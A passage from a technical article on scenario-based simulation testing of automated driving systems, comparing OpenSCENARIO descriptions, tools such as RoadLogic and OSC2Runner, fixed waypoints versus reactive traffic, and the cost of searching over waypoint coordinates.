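            position([15..25]m, ahead_of: ego, at: start)
            lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
            position([5..15]m, ahead_of: ego, at: end)
```

The waypoint version satisfies this description if the ego vehicle drives at 12 m/s, because the gap shrinks from 20 metres at the start to 10 metres when the lane change ends.

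The DSL also permits direct instructions. In ASAM's *Storyboard*, which explains how to convert XML scenarios, a lane change becomes `car1.change_lane(1, right)` inside a four-second block. ASAM also lists checks and coverage metrics among the language's features, so a DSL file can include the criteria for a verdict. With XML, other tools have to supply those criteria.

Tools support the OpenSCENARIO 2 language less consistently than the XML format. Intel Labs' *OpenSCENARIO 2*, the documentation for an open-source program that runs scenarios, lists constraints as only partly supported. Commercial tools such as Foretellix's Foretify also read the language. Two open-source projects from 2026 show how much the translation can vary.

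### RoadLogic: a solver and a motion planner

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* describes a tool that works out a complete scenario before the run. It first turns the description into an automaton, a diagram of stages with a condition on each transition between them. For the cut-in, the conditions specify the lanes and gaps at the start and end.

A logic solver then searches for a plan that meets the conditions in order. It uses a coarse grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide. Time advances in steps of, for example, one second. At every step, the solver chooses each car's change of speed and whether it changes lane. General rules prevent collisions, forbid lane changes in consecutive steps and keep the cars moving. If no plan of a given length works, the solver adds a step and tries again.

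This method favours short plans. If the NPC vehicle starts 20 metres ahead and the cars keep to 10 and 12 m/s, the gap reaches 14 metres after three seconds, which satisfies the end condition. The solver could therefore finish the cut-in two seconds earlier than the waypoint example does, unless the scenario specifies the timing.

The plan gives each car a series of waypoints with deadlines. On the grid, a lane change is a jump from one row to the next, so RoadLogic uses FrenetiX, a motion planner for the CommonRoad simulation framework, to drive the cars along continuous paths. FrenetiX repeatedly generates short candidate paths, discards those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and picks the one that scores best on criteria that can include risk, comfort and distance from the planned route. Finally, a monitor checks the recorded movements against the automaton. If they don't match,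 RoadLogic rejects the scenario and makes a new plan.

The researchers tried seven descriptions, including car following, a lane change, and several kinds of overtaking. They generated ten scenarios from each, and all 70 matched their descriptions. Most took minutes to generate. But the ten versions of each scenario were very similar, because the solver tends to produce a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one.

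To get more variety, the researchers drew starting distances and other parameters at random and generated 50 scenarios per description. The scenarios varied much more, but some runs no longer matched the description and others timed out. An overtaking scenario in which the slower car had to stay in its lane caused many of the timeouts. Their measure of variety compares only which grid cells the cars occupied, so it would not distinguish between two cut-ins on the same path at different speeds.

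A scenario can match its description and still miss the author's intent. In one example, the description of overtaking required one car to start behind the other in the same lane, move to its left, and end ahead of it in the same lane. In one run, the faster car moved to the left lane and passed, and then the slower car moved into the left lane behind it. The monitor accepted this, although the faster car never returned to its original lane. The fix was to add a constraint that kept the slower car in its lane.

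RoadLogic has not yet tested a separate ADS in this way. FrenetiX drove all the cars, including the one that would normally be the ego vehicle, using waypoints from the same plan. An ADS such as Autoware would choose its own speed, so the other cars' deadlines might no longer fit. The tool also covers only part of the language and only motorways, and CARLA support is still only planned.

### OSC2Runner: a program that runs in CARLA

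*OSC2Runner* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) instead translates the DSL into a behaviour tree, a structure of small tasks that the program evaluates at every time step. A `serial` block becomes a sequence of tasks, a `parallel` block starts several tasks together, and an action such as `change_lane` calls a routine that controls a car in CARLA. OSC2Runner computes speeds and distances during the run, so an NPC vehicle can react to another car's position.

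In the first test, a lorry overtakes the ego vehicle, cuts in once it is 10 metres ahead, and slows down. The ego vehicle changes lane when the gap falls below 12 metres, and both vehicles later stop in front of an obstacle.

Gamage and Gamage report that the ego vehicle began to react at a gap of 11.71 metres, on the exact time step at which the gap crossed the threshold. But the script sets the threshold at 12 metres. If the lorry was driving 10 km/h slower than the ego vehicle, as the script specifies, the gap would have taken about two time steps of 0.05 seconds to shrink by those 29 centimetres. This is consistent with the 100-millisecond delay they measured between the lorry's signal that it had stopped and the ego vehicle's response. A delay this small would still affect a fitness function that measures gaps in centimetres.

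The second test shows how much a tool has to decide for itself. A car brakes from 80 km/h, and the script describes the braking only as "asap" or "smooth":

| Road | Instruction | Peak deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | asap | 12.0 m/s² | 28.3 m |
| Dry | smooth | 2.5 m/s² | 95.2 m |
| Wet | asap | 3.5 m/s² | 125.4 m |

In OSC2Runner, "smooth" means braking at no more than 2.5 m/s². With the same script, a tool that allowed 3.5 m/s² would stop the car in roughly 70 metres. The simulator also affects stopping distance. Under an instruction that stopped it within 28.3 metres on a dry road, the car needed 125.4 metres on a wet one.

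Gamage and Gamage criticise RoadLogic, saying that its external solver causes delays that upset the timing of the simulation. This seems mistaken, because the solver finishes before the simulation starts. OSC2Runner itself slows down with dozens of vehicles, because it evaluates its conditions in Python at every step. Neither tool has yet been used to test an ADS. In OSC2Runner, the script itself controlled when the ego vehicle changed lane and braked, and a connection to Autoware is planned.

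### Who translates, and what survives

The same cut-in can take any of these forms:

| Form | What does the translation | What a search can change | What remains of the author's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints in Drivora's template | the test method's adapter, before the run | individual positions, speeds and start times | one path |
| OpenSCENARIO XML actions | the simulator's director, during the run | parameters such as a trigger distance or duration | the manoeuvre and what starts it |
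| Scenic | Scenic and its simulator interface | values within the ranges | spatial relations and rules of behaviour |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL constraints | a solver or other tool | values within the ranges, or the constraints themselves | the situations at the start and end |

Waypoints are easier to support than a full scenario language because they leave the executor little to interpret. An executor that reads XML actions has to implement lane changes, triggers and much else, and CARLA's incomplete support after six years suggests that this takes a lot of work. Waypoints also allow a search more freedom, since it can move a single point halfway through a lane change, whereas with an XML event it is limited to the shapes and parameters in the standard.

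The more abstract forms work better when the map changes. In the DSL version, the NPC vehicle starts in the lane to the left of the ego vehicle, wherever that lane is. A waypoint at y = 3.50 is in the ego vehicle's lane only on a road with the right layout, and the file doesn't record that the waypoint was meant to be in that lane.

### Compiling an abstract description into waypoints

Testers can use more than one of these forms. By default, users of Scenario Simulator v2 write scenarios in a format from TIER IV, the company behind AWSIM, and the framework converts them to OpenSCENARIO before running them, as *Combination with Autoware and Scenario simulator v2* explains. MathWorks' export function turns a car's movements into an OpenSCENARIO trajectory. ASAM mentions generating concrete XML scenarios from abstract DSL descriptions as a reason to keep its two standards aligned.

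Other converters connect formats at a similar level. RoadLogic cites a 2023 tool that translates OpenSCENARIO XML into CommonRoad's format. The CommonRoad-CARLA interface brings CommonRoad scenarios into CARLA, and SCTrans turns recordings of real traffic into scenario files for high-fidelity simulators.

RoadLogic comes closest to a compiler for Drivora, because its solver already produces waypoints. For the cut-in, it might choose a gap of 20 metres from the range of 15 to 25 and a speed of 10 m/s. An adapter could draw the smooth curve between the lanes, convert the positions to coordinates in a CARLA town and write them into an `npc_vehicles` entry. Drivora could then run the scenario without supporting the DSL. No one seems to have built such an adapter yet. It would also have to handle the deadlines in RoadLogic's plan, since a Drivora waypoint probably has a speed but no time.

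Converting a concrete scenario back into an abstract one is much harder, because nobody can tell from the finished entry whether its author wanted a gap of exactly 20 metres or would have accepted anything from 15 to 25. Even ASAM couldn't convert everything from XML to the first version of the DSL. According to its migration guide, the DSL had no equivalent for conditions that depend on a traffic light, for example.

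For this reason, a group that compiles scenarios should keep the abstract description alongside the waypoints. It could then recompile the cut-in for a different road and check how a search has changed the scenario. If a mutation moves the last waypoints back into the left lane, the file is still valid and the executor will run it, but the NPC vehicle no longer ends up in front of the ego vehicle, and the ADS would pass easily. A monitor like RoadLogic's could report that the cut-in hadn't happened, so that the tester doesn't count the run as a pass.

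## Do fixed waypoints still test the right thing when the driving system changes?

A search method fits its waypoints to one driving system because it keeps the scenarios in which that system came closest to a crash. Another system may reach the same stretch of road earlier or later, and the NPC vehicle then maneuvers at the wrong moment. The lane change from the waypoint table shows how much this timing can matter.

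### One lane change at four ego speeds

The NPC vehicle starts 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, drives at 10 m/s and moves over between t = 2 s and t = 5 s. Halfway through the lane change, at 3.5 seconds, it is at x = 55. An ego vehicle that starts at position 0 and holds a speed of v has by then covered 3.5v metres, so the distance between the centres of the two cars is

gap = 55 − 3.5v.

For cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, this gives:

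| Ego speed | Gap halfway | What happens if the ego vehicle doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | nothing, since the gap never changes |
| 12 m/s | 13 m | it hits the NPC vehicle from behind, almost 3 seconds after the lane change ends |
| 15 m/s | 2.5 m | the cars are side by side, and the NPC vehicle steers into it |
| 20 m/s | −15 m | nothing, since it has already passed |

A collision oracle passes the ego vehicles at 10 and 20 m/s because of timing, although neither had to do anything to avoid a collision. The slower vehicle's pass isn't evidence of careful driving, since the fastest vehicle passes too, even though slower driving is often safer in real traffic.

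Fixed movement can also cause crashes that are not the ADS's fault. Suppose another NPC vehicle follows the ego vehicle at 15 m/s, 15 metres behind, and the ego vehicle slows to 10 m/s to make room for the cut-in. A human driver would brake too, but a car on fixed waypoints keeps going and hits the ego vehicle about two seconds later. The more cautious the ADS is, the sooner this happens.

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often replayed traffic fails in this way. They took recorded drives, gave the automated vehicle a different but feasible path or speed, and had all other road users repeat their recorded movements. At least one road user collided with the automated vehicle in 83.46% of 2,636 scenarios. They had picked scenarios in which the new movement would cause a conflict, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary tests. But they also required that the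 other drivers could reasonably have avoided the conflict, so real traffic would have prevented most of these crashes.

### Timing the NPC vehicle by the ego vehicle

The conflict returns if the tester describes the NPC vehicle's movement relative to the ego vehicle. For example, the NPC vehicle could drive 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle and start its lane change when it is 10 metres ahead. The gap would then shrink from 20 to 10 metres in two seconds, whatever the ego vehicle's speed. Halfway through the lane change, 1.5 seconds after it starts, the gap would be 10 − 5 × 1.5 = 2.5 metres.

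This is the original scenario when the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s. When it drives at 10 m/s, the NPC vehicle drives at 5 m/s, and halfway through the lane change the ego vehicle is at 35 metres and the NPC vehicle is at 37.5 metres. Both driving systems now face the same close cut-in, although it happens at different places on the road.

Researchers call the degree to which other road users respond to the ego vehicle "reactivity". The rule above doesn't fully specify it, because it doesn't define whether the NPC vehicle keeps adjusting its speed once it has started to move over. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² as soon as the lane change begins. If the NPC vehicle stays at 10 m/s from then on, the centres of the cars never come closer than 5.8 metres, which leaves 1.3 metres between the bumpers, and the ADS passes. If the NPC vehicle instead continues to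 drive 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, the same braking doesn't reduce the closing speed, so the cars touch after about 1.5 seconds and the ADS fails.

### An experiment with three kinds of NPC behaviour

Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein (2025), in *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing*, studied this choice in a CARLA-based simulation of a single conflict. The ego vehicle drives straight across a four-arm junction while another car crosses from the right. The other car always takes the same path, and only its speed depends on the type of behaviour:

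| Behaviour | How the other car chooses its speed | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | keeps its starting speed | 6,804 |
| Synchronised | speeds up or slows down to cause a collision, then holds its speed after a set point | 20,412 |
| Adaptive | keeps trying to cause a collision until the end | 27,216 |

The starting speeds ranged from 3 to 20 m/s, and the cars were 0.3 to 5 seconds from the conflict. A number called the priority level described the timing of their arrivals. At 0, the timing is in the middle of the range that leads to a collision, and beyond 1 or −1, one car gets through before the other arrives.

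Glasmacher and colleagues ran all 54,432 scenarios on eight simple driving systems, or 435,456 simulated cases in total. The systems came from four designs, each with one variant that kept its speed towards the junction and one that slowed to 3 m/s. The first design didn't react at all. The second had an emergency brake that slowed the car at 9.81 m/s² when a collision was less than a second away or the other car was very close. The third, the "intersection assist", gently sped up or slowed down to avoid arriving at the same time as the other car. The fourth combined the assist with the brake.

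As expected, the adaptive car generally caused the most crashes. The ego vehicle could avoid a collision only by stopping before the conflict area, unless the starting positions already made one impossible.

The synchronised car caused more crashes than the constant-speed car when the ego vehicle had no emergency brake, but fewer when it had one. Glasmacher and colleagues explain that the synchronised car aims for a priority level of 0, which makes the conflict easier for the brake to prevent. A car that would only have clipped the ego vehicle now arrives right in front of it, so a brake that monitors distance and time to collision probably gets a clearer signal.

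Synchronising early can also make the vehicles miss each other. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the crossing point at 10 m/s, and the other car sets its speed to arrive in two seconds, assuming the ego vehicle will hold its speed. If the ADS instead slows the ego vehicle steadily to 3 m/s over that time, it covers only 13 metres, and the other car crosses in front of it. In the experiment, cases with early synchronisation produced even fewer crashes than those with constant speed.

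With the ego vehicle that didn't react, the order changed again, and the synchronised car caused more crashes than the adaptive one. This was mostly due to their acceleration and braking limits, not reactivity. The synchronised car's limit was always 9.81 m/s², while the adaptive car's varied between 1 and 9.81 m/s². The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of how long a car reacts from that of how strongly it can react.

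Crash severity didn't follow the crash counts either. The other car's impact speeds were highest when it drove at constant speed. Its two reactive behaviours led to similar impact speeds when the ego vehicle had the intersection assist, but quite different ones when the ego vehicle had the emergency brake.

Glasmacher and colleagues conclude that scoring every ADS relative to a reference driver doesn't cancel out the effects of NPC behaviour, because those effects depend on the system under test. If one laboratory finds that an ADS crashes half as often as a reference driver in constant-speed traffic, another laboratory can't assume the same improvement in synchronised traffic.

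The eight systems tested were short control rules at one junction, not complete driving systems. The authors argue that the findings should carry over to other scenarios, since the rules for the other car don't depend on what kind of road user it is. This is convincing for the general claim that NPC behaviour affects results, but less so for the order of the three behaviours, which already changed among these eight simple systems.

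### How much detail a cut-in needs

Even when every NPC movement is fixed in advance, a description of that movement that suits one driver can give misleading results with another. De Gelder and Op den Camp showed this with their 362 motorway cut-ins, each simulated at ten headways. They tested seven simplified descriptions of the other car's movement and four driver models. Each model was meant to represent the skilled and attentive human driver with whom UN Regulation 157 compares automated lane keeping systems.

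The drivers differed a great deal even with the recorded movements. These are the failures in 3,620 simulations:

| Driver model | How it brakes | Collisions | Time to collision below 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reg157 | firmly, once the time to collision falls below a limit | 349 | 2,249 |
| CCHDM | hard, after a delay of 0.6 s, once it falls below 2 s | 538 | 457 |
| RSS | when the safe distances ahead and to the side are both violated | 266 | 157 |
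| FSM | early and gently | 387 | 205 |

(Collisions can outnumber the other failures because a car that hits the ego vehicle from the side was never in front of it, so the simulation computed no time to collision.)

De Gelder and Op den Camp scored each simplified description by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the original failures that the simplified version reproduces. Precision is the share of its own failures that also occurred in the original. The F1 score combines them:

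F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision).

One description made the lane change instantaneous, which gave the driver behind less time to react. The drivers then failed many tests that they had passed with the recorded movement, so precision was low and the F1 score usually fell sharply.

For the Reg157 driver and the two criteria that measure danger short of a collision, the descriptions that included the other car's acceleration scored best, even the one with the instantaneous lane change. That driver is very sensitive to how the car in front accelerates or brakes. For most other combinations of driver and criterion, a statistical method that compresses the whole movement into four or five numbers scored best.

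The study recommends that the regulation require testers to justify their choice of parameters for the system and criterion at hand. It supports waypoints in one respect, since a dense list of them can store the recorded lane change almost unchanged, without having to assume a constant speed. But the study doesn't test reactivity, because the other car never responds to the ego vehicle in any of the seven descriptions.

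The experiment also avoids most of the timing problem by starting every driver model just before the cut-in, at the recorded speed and a chosen headway. Fixed movement works much better under these conditions than after a long approach in which each ADS picks its own speed. The conditions are hard to create in Drivora because its template has no field for the ego vehicle's initial speed.

### A driver model in place of a trajectory

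The original GeoScenario language used predefined trajectories with triggers. Some of its creators later concluded that this wasn't enough. In *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-Based Testing*, Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2024) extend the language with simulated drivers that pursue goals and plan their own paths during the run.

A behaviour tree decides what such a driver does next. In the cut-in example, the NPC vehicle keeps to its lane for four seconds. It then waits until it is about 5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle before starting a lane change, aiming to finish 5 metres ahead and 3 m/s slower.

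A planner turns this goal into movement. It predicts where the ego vehicle will be, assuming constant speed, and picks several possible end points for the lane change. It connects the NPC vehicle's current state to each one with a smooth curve, using one fifth-degree polynomial for movement along the lane and another for movement across it. It rejects curves that would require impossible acceleration, leave the road or hit something, then chooses the one that scores best on comfort, progress, distance from other objects and other factors. Testers can switch off the collision check to simulate a reckless driver. The planner is meant to run three times a second, so the NPC vehicle can respond when the ego vehicle does something unexpected.

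Queiroz and colleagues tried their model on 18 kinds of vehicle-to-vehicle conflict from a crash catalogue by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. They judged that 14 need a path or speed that depends on the ego vehicle, which makes predefined trajectories impractical. The other four, such as a car ahead that brakes as the ego vehicle approaches, work with fixed paths and a trigger. The model could express all 18 except for one variant in which a parked car makes a U-turn, and 17 ran as intended without changes to the map.

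The figure of 14 reflects a judgement about what each conflict requires, made by the people who built the alternative. A tester with one predictable ADS could still adjust the waypoints by hand until the cut-in works, so "impractical" doesn't mean impossible. But the tester would have to adjust them again for every new ADS, so the scenario would not be reusable.

The driver model also produces fairly realistic movement. Queiroz and colleagues replaced 100 recorded vehicles at a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada, with simulated ones. On average, the simulated vehicle was 4.27 metres from where the real one had been at the same moment. After they adjusted settings such as speed and reaction time to match each driver, the average distance fell to 1.24 metres.

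Finally, they tested the cut-in on WISE ADS, a driving system that their university has also tested on public roads. The 2022 preprint by Queiroz and colleagues gives the settings and results of several runs, including these four:

| Gap at which the lane change starts | Planned final gap | Planned speed difference | Actual starting gap | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | −2 m | −5 m/s | 2.07 m | no |
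| 2 m | −5 m | −5 m/s | 2.05 m | yes |
| 5 m | −5 m | −5 m/s | 5.49 m | no |
| 5 m | −10 m | −10 m/s | 5.60 m | yes |

A negative final gap means that the planner aims for a spot the ego vehicle will already have reached if it doesn't brake. The second and third runs differ only in when the lane change starts, and the larger starting gap gave WISE ADS enough time to avoid the crash. Although WISE ADS behaves differently from run to run, the actual starting gaps are close to the requested ones, which a fixed schedule can't ensure.

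Driver models make the simulation more complicated. On the authors' computer, the program updated the vehicles on time in over 98% of steps with ten simulated drivers, but in only 79% with 15 when it also checked for obstacles. The authors suggest using driver models for the vehicles that interact with the ego vehicle and predefined trajectories for the rest. Other tools also need GeoScenario's software to run the behaviour tree in the scenario file. DynNPC's strategies would create the same kind of dependence in Drivora.

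### Reactive traffic can change the ranking

The nuPlan benchmark shows how changing the traffic affects a comparison between planners, the parts of an ADS that choose the path. It tests planners on situations from recorded drives. According to *Towards learning-based planning (2024)*, other road users can repeat their recorded movements, or vehicles can follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that adjusts a car's speed based on the car ahead.

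Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, added SMART, a traffic model trained on real driving. Cars under IDM ignore vehicles in neighbouring lanes, whereas SMART takes all nearby traffic into account. The scores run from 0 to 100, and a collision that is the planner's fault brings the score for that scenario to zero:

| Planner | Replay | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
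| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO (learning and rules) | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner (learning) | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| Recorded human path | 94 | 80 | 76 |

PDM-Closed and PLUTO tie on replayed traffic, but PDM-Closed leads by five or six points when the traffic reacts. The last row shows the same timing problem when the driver's path is fixed instead of the traffic. The human driver's recorded path fits the recorded traffic almost perfectly but does much worse when the other cars move differently, because it can't respond to them.

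Making traffic reactive doesn't settle which planner is better. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a different learned traffic model on a set of difficult scenarios. PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 under IDM to 67.33 under the learned model, while Diffusion Planner rose from 68.83 to 75.70 and overtook it. When Hagedorn and colleagues switched from IDM to SMART on a difficult set of the same name, both scores fell and PDM-Closed stayed ahead by 74 to 63.

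Different planners therefore score best under the two traffic models, even though both models were learned from real driving and are presented as more realistic than IDM. One possible reason is that Peng and colleagues let only the vehicles most involved with the ego vehicle react, while the others repeat the recording. This may favour planners that learned to imitate recorded drivers. The recorded human path scores very well in their benchmark but poorly with SMART. Testers who replace fixed waypoints with reactive traffic therefore have to report which traffic model they used, as they would the simulator version.

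### What fixed paths are good for

Fixed paths give every ADS the same traffic. If two systems approach a junction at the same speed and only one hits the crossing car, the difference must come from the systems or from random variation in the simulation. With reactive traffic, if one ADS brakes slightly earlier, the crossing car may speed up in response, and a few seconds later the two systems are in different situations. The tester then has to work out whether one ADS drove better or had an easier encounter.

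Fixed waypoints also make faults easier to find. After a crash, a developer can change one planning setting and rerun the scenario, and the other cars will do what they did before. Once the fault is fixed, the developer can use the same file to check that later versions of the ADS don't bring it back. A reactive simulation can be repeatable too (Hagedorn and colleagues made SMART always choose its most likely movement), but any change to the ADS may still change how the traffic behaves.

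Traffic that yields readily can hide faults. Hagedorn and colleagues found that IDM cars often leave large gaps and yield early, which inflates the planners' scores. A car on fixed waypoints won't brake for an ADS that pulls out in front of it.

Still, traffic that moves the same way on the map isn't always the same test for the ego vehicle. The lane change was identical at all four ego speeds, but only two of the four ego vehicles had anything to avoid. Fixed paths therefore work well for repeated tests of one ADS and for comparing systems that reach the conflict at about the same time and speed, but poorly for comparing a slow system with a fast one over a long route.

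Glasmacher and colleagues suggest choosing how other road users move based on the purpose of the test. If the ADS can't respond to a road user, that road user's movement can be fixed. A test meant to push the ADS to its limits needs an opponent that keeps trying to collide with it until the end. For ordinary traffic, neither approach fits well, so the tester needs a realistic driver model, if a suitable one exists.

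### Triggers and adjustable speeds

The smallest change to a waypoint scenario is to add a trigger. The trigger corrects when the lane change starts, but not how fast the cars approach each other. Suppose the NPC vehicle in the example still drives at 10 m/s and starts to move over when the gap reaches 10 metres. An ego vehicle at 15 m/s gets the original test. At 12 m/s, the gap takes five seconds to shrink to 10 metres and is still 7 metres halfway through the lane change, so the test is much easier. At 10 m/s, the gap never shrinks and the trigger never fires, so the tester should record that run as "not tested".

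Another option is to keep the waypoint positions and adjust the speeds. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s instead of 15, the NPC vehicle can slow down by the same proportion, from 10 to 6.7 m/s. It then reaches the middle of its lane change at x = 55 after 5.25 seconds, when the ego vehicle is at x = 52.5. This restores the 2.5-metre gap at the same place on the road.

The two tests still aren't equally hard. The cars now approach each other at 3.3 m/s instead of 5 m/s, and the lane change takes 4.5 seconds instead of 3, so the slower ADS has 50% more time to notice the other car and brake. That is fair if the tester wants to let a slower system benefit from its lower speed, but not if the tester wants to give both systems the same problem.

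The executor would have to update the NPC vehicle's speed during the run and stop updating it when the lane change begins. If it kept updating the speed after that, the NPC vehicle would slow down whenever the ego vehicle did, and the ADS could avoid it only by stopping or steering away. ASAM's `SynchronizeAction` already adjusts speeds in a similar way, but Drivora's published template has no field for this.

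Adjustable speed suits junctions best, because the crossing car can stay on one path. In their preprint, Queiroz and colleagues list a fixed path and a variable speed for drivers who run a red light or a stop sign, and for several turning conflicts. For cut-ins and merges, they call for a new path as well as a variable speed, because the right place to change lanes depends on where the ego vehicle is.

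### Reuse the scenario or rerun the search?

Researchers can also keep using fixed waypoints and run the search again for each ADS to find the timing that is dangerous for that system. If the new ADS drives at 10 m/s, the search might slow the NPC vehicle or move it closer, so the scenario file doesn't need any reactive behaviour.

This approach reuses the method but discards the scenarios it found earlier. It suits a team looking for faults in its own ADS, but is less suitable for comparing systems because the systems no longer run the same tests.

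Running the same scenarios on two systems can still favor one of them, depending on where the scenarios came from. Suppose a search on system A finds 50 crashes, and system B crashes in only 12 of those scenarios. B looks much better, but the search chose those scenarios because A crashed in them. A search on B might find 50 crashes of which A would avoid 38. A fair comparison needs scenarios from both searches, or from a source that used neither system. It should also leave out runs in which the planned conflict never took place.

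*Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing (2025)* reports results for both kinds of reuse. Its tool, TrafficComposer, generated 120 scenarios, which the researchers ran unchanged on six driving systems. In 37 scenarios, at least one system crashed or broke a traffic rule. The researchers then used the scenarios as starting points for an existing search method, which they ran anew on each system. The search found 53% to 117% more failures on average, depending on the system, than it did from its original starting points, and it found the first failure in 28% to 58% less time.

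A scenario can therefore be useful for a new ADS even if it causes no failure when replayed. For example, an ego vehicle at 10 m/s never meets the lane change, but the scenario already has two cars in the right lanes and a plausible cut-in, so a search may need to change only a speed or a start time to make it dangerous.

*Bug2Scenario (2026)* proposes keeping the cause the same when a search varies a known failure. It starts from a scenario that has already failed, the recorded run, and any evidence of what went wrong, and generates variations that should trigger the same fault. It then separates runs with no failure, runs with a different failure, and runs whose outcome and recording both match the original cause. If an ADS hit the NPC vehicle because it ignored cars until they had fully entered its lane, a useful variation could change every waypoint as long as it still exposed that mistake.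 Running the same variations on a different ADS would show whether it has the same fault, which a single replay with the wrong timing could easily miss.

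## What do waypoints cost in search effort, physical realism and readability?

To adapt the lane change to a new ADS, a search has to change the waypoints. The eleven positions in the waypoint table form a lane change only together, so most random changes produce a path that no driver would choose, and some produce one that no car could follow.

### Four parameters or 22 coordinates

On a given road, four numbers describe the lane change: the starting gap, speed, start time and duration. Eleven waypoints with two coordinates each take 22 numbers, or 33 if each waypoint also has a speed, as in MoDitector. With ten possible values per number, the four numbers give 10,000 scenarios and the 22 coordinates give 10²².

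No search tries every combination, so the effect of a single mutation matters more than the number of combinations. Suppose the lane change would be more dangerous half a second later. A search over parameters only has to change the start time from 2 to 2.5 seconds, while a search over coordinates has to lower six y values by the right amounts, for example from 0.91 to 0.26 and from 1.75 to 0.91. If it moves each value up or down at random, all six go down in one of 64 attempts on average, and the amounts will probably still be wrong.

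Crossover has a similar problem. Suppose one parent starts to change lanes after two seconds and the other after three. A child that follows the first parent for 3.5 seconds and then the second moves 1.75 metres to the right, then back to 0.91 metres. If the child instead takes its start time from one parent and its speed from the other, it still changes lanes normally.

A larger number of dimensions also makes it harder to recognise new scenarios. Yan and colleagues sort theirs into "species" and treat two scenarios as different species if at least one parameter differs by more than

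τᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / C^(1/D),

where bᵢ − aᵢ is the parameter's range, D the number of parameters and C a constant. If C is 10,000, the threshold is a tenth of the range with four parameters but about two thirds of it with 22. Two lane changes could then be 2 metres apart at every waypoint and still count as the same species.

The larger space contains scenarios that the four parameters can't express. For example, the NPC vehicle could start to move over, pause and return to its lane. Yan and colleagues found a related crash in CARLA, where an NPC vehicle moved slightly over the lane line and stayed there until Interfuser, an end-to-end driving system, ran into it. But they found it by searching named parameters, so a tester who wants such scenarios may only need to add a few more, such as how far the vehicle moves sideways.

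Most researchers have controlled traffic fairly coarsely. Of the 32 works that Zhong and colleagues surveyed, 16 set values for other road users only at the start of a run, and five control them at every time step. The speed and action series in *From Conflicts to Collisions* lie in between, with ten values for a five-second lane change.

### Experiments with different search spaces

No published experiment seems to have compared raw waypoints with manoeuvre parameters using the same search algorithm and the same ADS. The closest evidence comes from tests that vary the shape of the road. In *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Humeniuk and Khomh (2025) tested the lane-keeping driver built into the BeamNG simulator. They compared describing each road by 17 curvature values with describing it in a "latent space", a set of numbers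 that a neural network learns from 10,000 example roads and can turn back into a road.

In two-hour searches, the best algorithm in the latent space found 4.14 times as many failures as the best one that changed the curvature values directly. Both spaces had 17 dimensions, so the number of dimensions can't explain the difference. One explanation is that mutations have different effects in the two spaces. Changing a single latent number could turn a left bend into a right bend, while doing the same in the curvature space would take coordinated changes to several values.

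However, the example roads probably contributed more. Humeniuk and Khomh had optimised them for sharp bends, so the latent space favoured difficult roads from the start. With random example roads, the advantage over the curvature values shrank to 71%, and there was no clear advantage in a second experiment, on placing obstacles for a drone. Still, their results show that a poor search space can make guidance nearly useless. A genetic algorithm that changed the curvature values did not find significantly more failures than random search.

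For traffic, Yan and colleagues' search over named parameters led to accidents in 27.21% of scenarios across five driving systems, compared with 14.10% for BehAVExplor, which describes traffic by waypoints. These results are harder to interpret because the two methods also use different algorithms and fitness functions. In the simplest cut-in with Apollo, BehAVExplor did better, with accidents in 23.1% of scenarios against at most 15.1% for the parameter search.

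Outside driving, *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares three ways to describe the position of a robot's tool. One uses angles and insertion depth and leaves out positions the robot can't reach, which reduces a grid of 99,127 combinations to 5,075. A search over the full grid could spend much of its time on impossible positions, and so could a search over waypoints.

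### What happens when one waypoint moves by a metre

A car's sideways acceleration can be estimated from three successive positions:

a ≈ (yᵢ₋₁ − 2yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁) / Δt².

Around the middle of the lane change, the y values are 0.91, 1.75 and 2.59 metres, half a second apart, and the acceleration is zero. If a mutation moves the middle waypoint one metre to the right, to 2.75, the acceleration there becomes

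(0.91 − 5.50 + 2.59) / 0.25 = −8 m/s².

This is close to the grip limit of a road tyre on dry asphalt, roughly 8 to 10 m/s², and more than most tyres can manage on a wet road. The car would also have to accelerate at almost 5 m/s² in the opposite direction half a second earlier.

Placing waypoints closer together in time makes this worse, because the acceleration calculation divides by the square of the time step. The same one-metre shift adds 2 m/s² if the waypoints are one second apart, but 200 m/s² if they are a tenth of a second apart. Dense waypoints describe a movement accurately, but this sensitivity makes them very difficult to mutate one at a time.

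Changes in speed can be unrealistic too. Suppose two waypoints are 5 metres apart, both with a speed of 10 m/s. If a search raises the speed at the second to 14 m/s, the car has to accelerate at 9.6 m/s² between them, about three times what an ordinary car can do. An increase to 11 m/s needs only 2.1 m/s².

A simulated car with realistic physics can't follow the mutated path exactly. Its controller reacts only once the car starts to drift off the path. The wheels then need time to turn, and the tyres provide limited sideways force. The car therefore cuts the corner, perhaps reaching y = 2.2 instead of 2.75, and may overshoot on the way back.

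The scenario that runs then differs from the one in the file. The fitness function scores the path the car drove, while the search stores and mutates the planned path, so the search might keep a waypoint because of a near miss that happened half a metre away.

Placing the car exactly on each point avoids this mismatch, but if the ADS then crashes because the car did not move normally, a tester may wrongly report a fault. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* warns that badly designed NPC trajectories can cause such false rejections.

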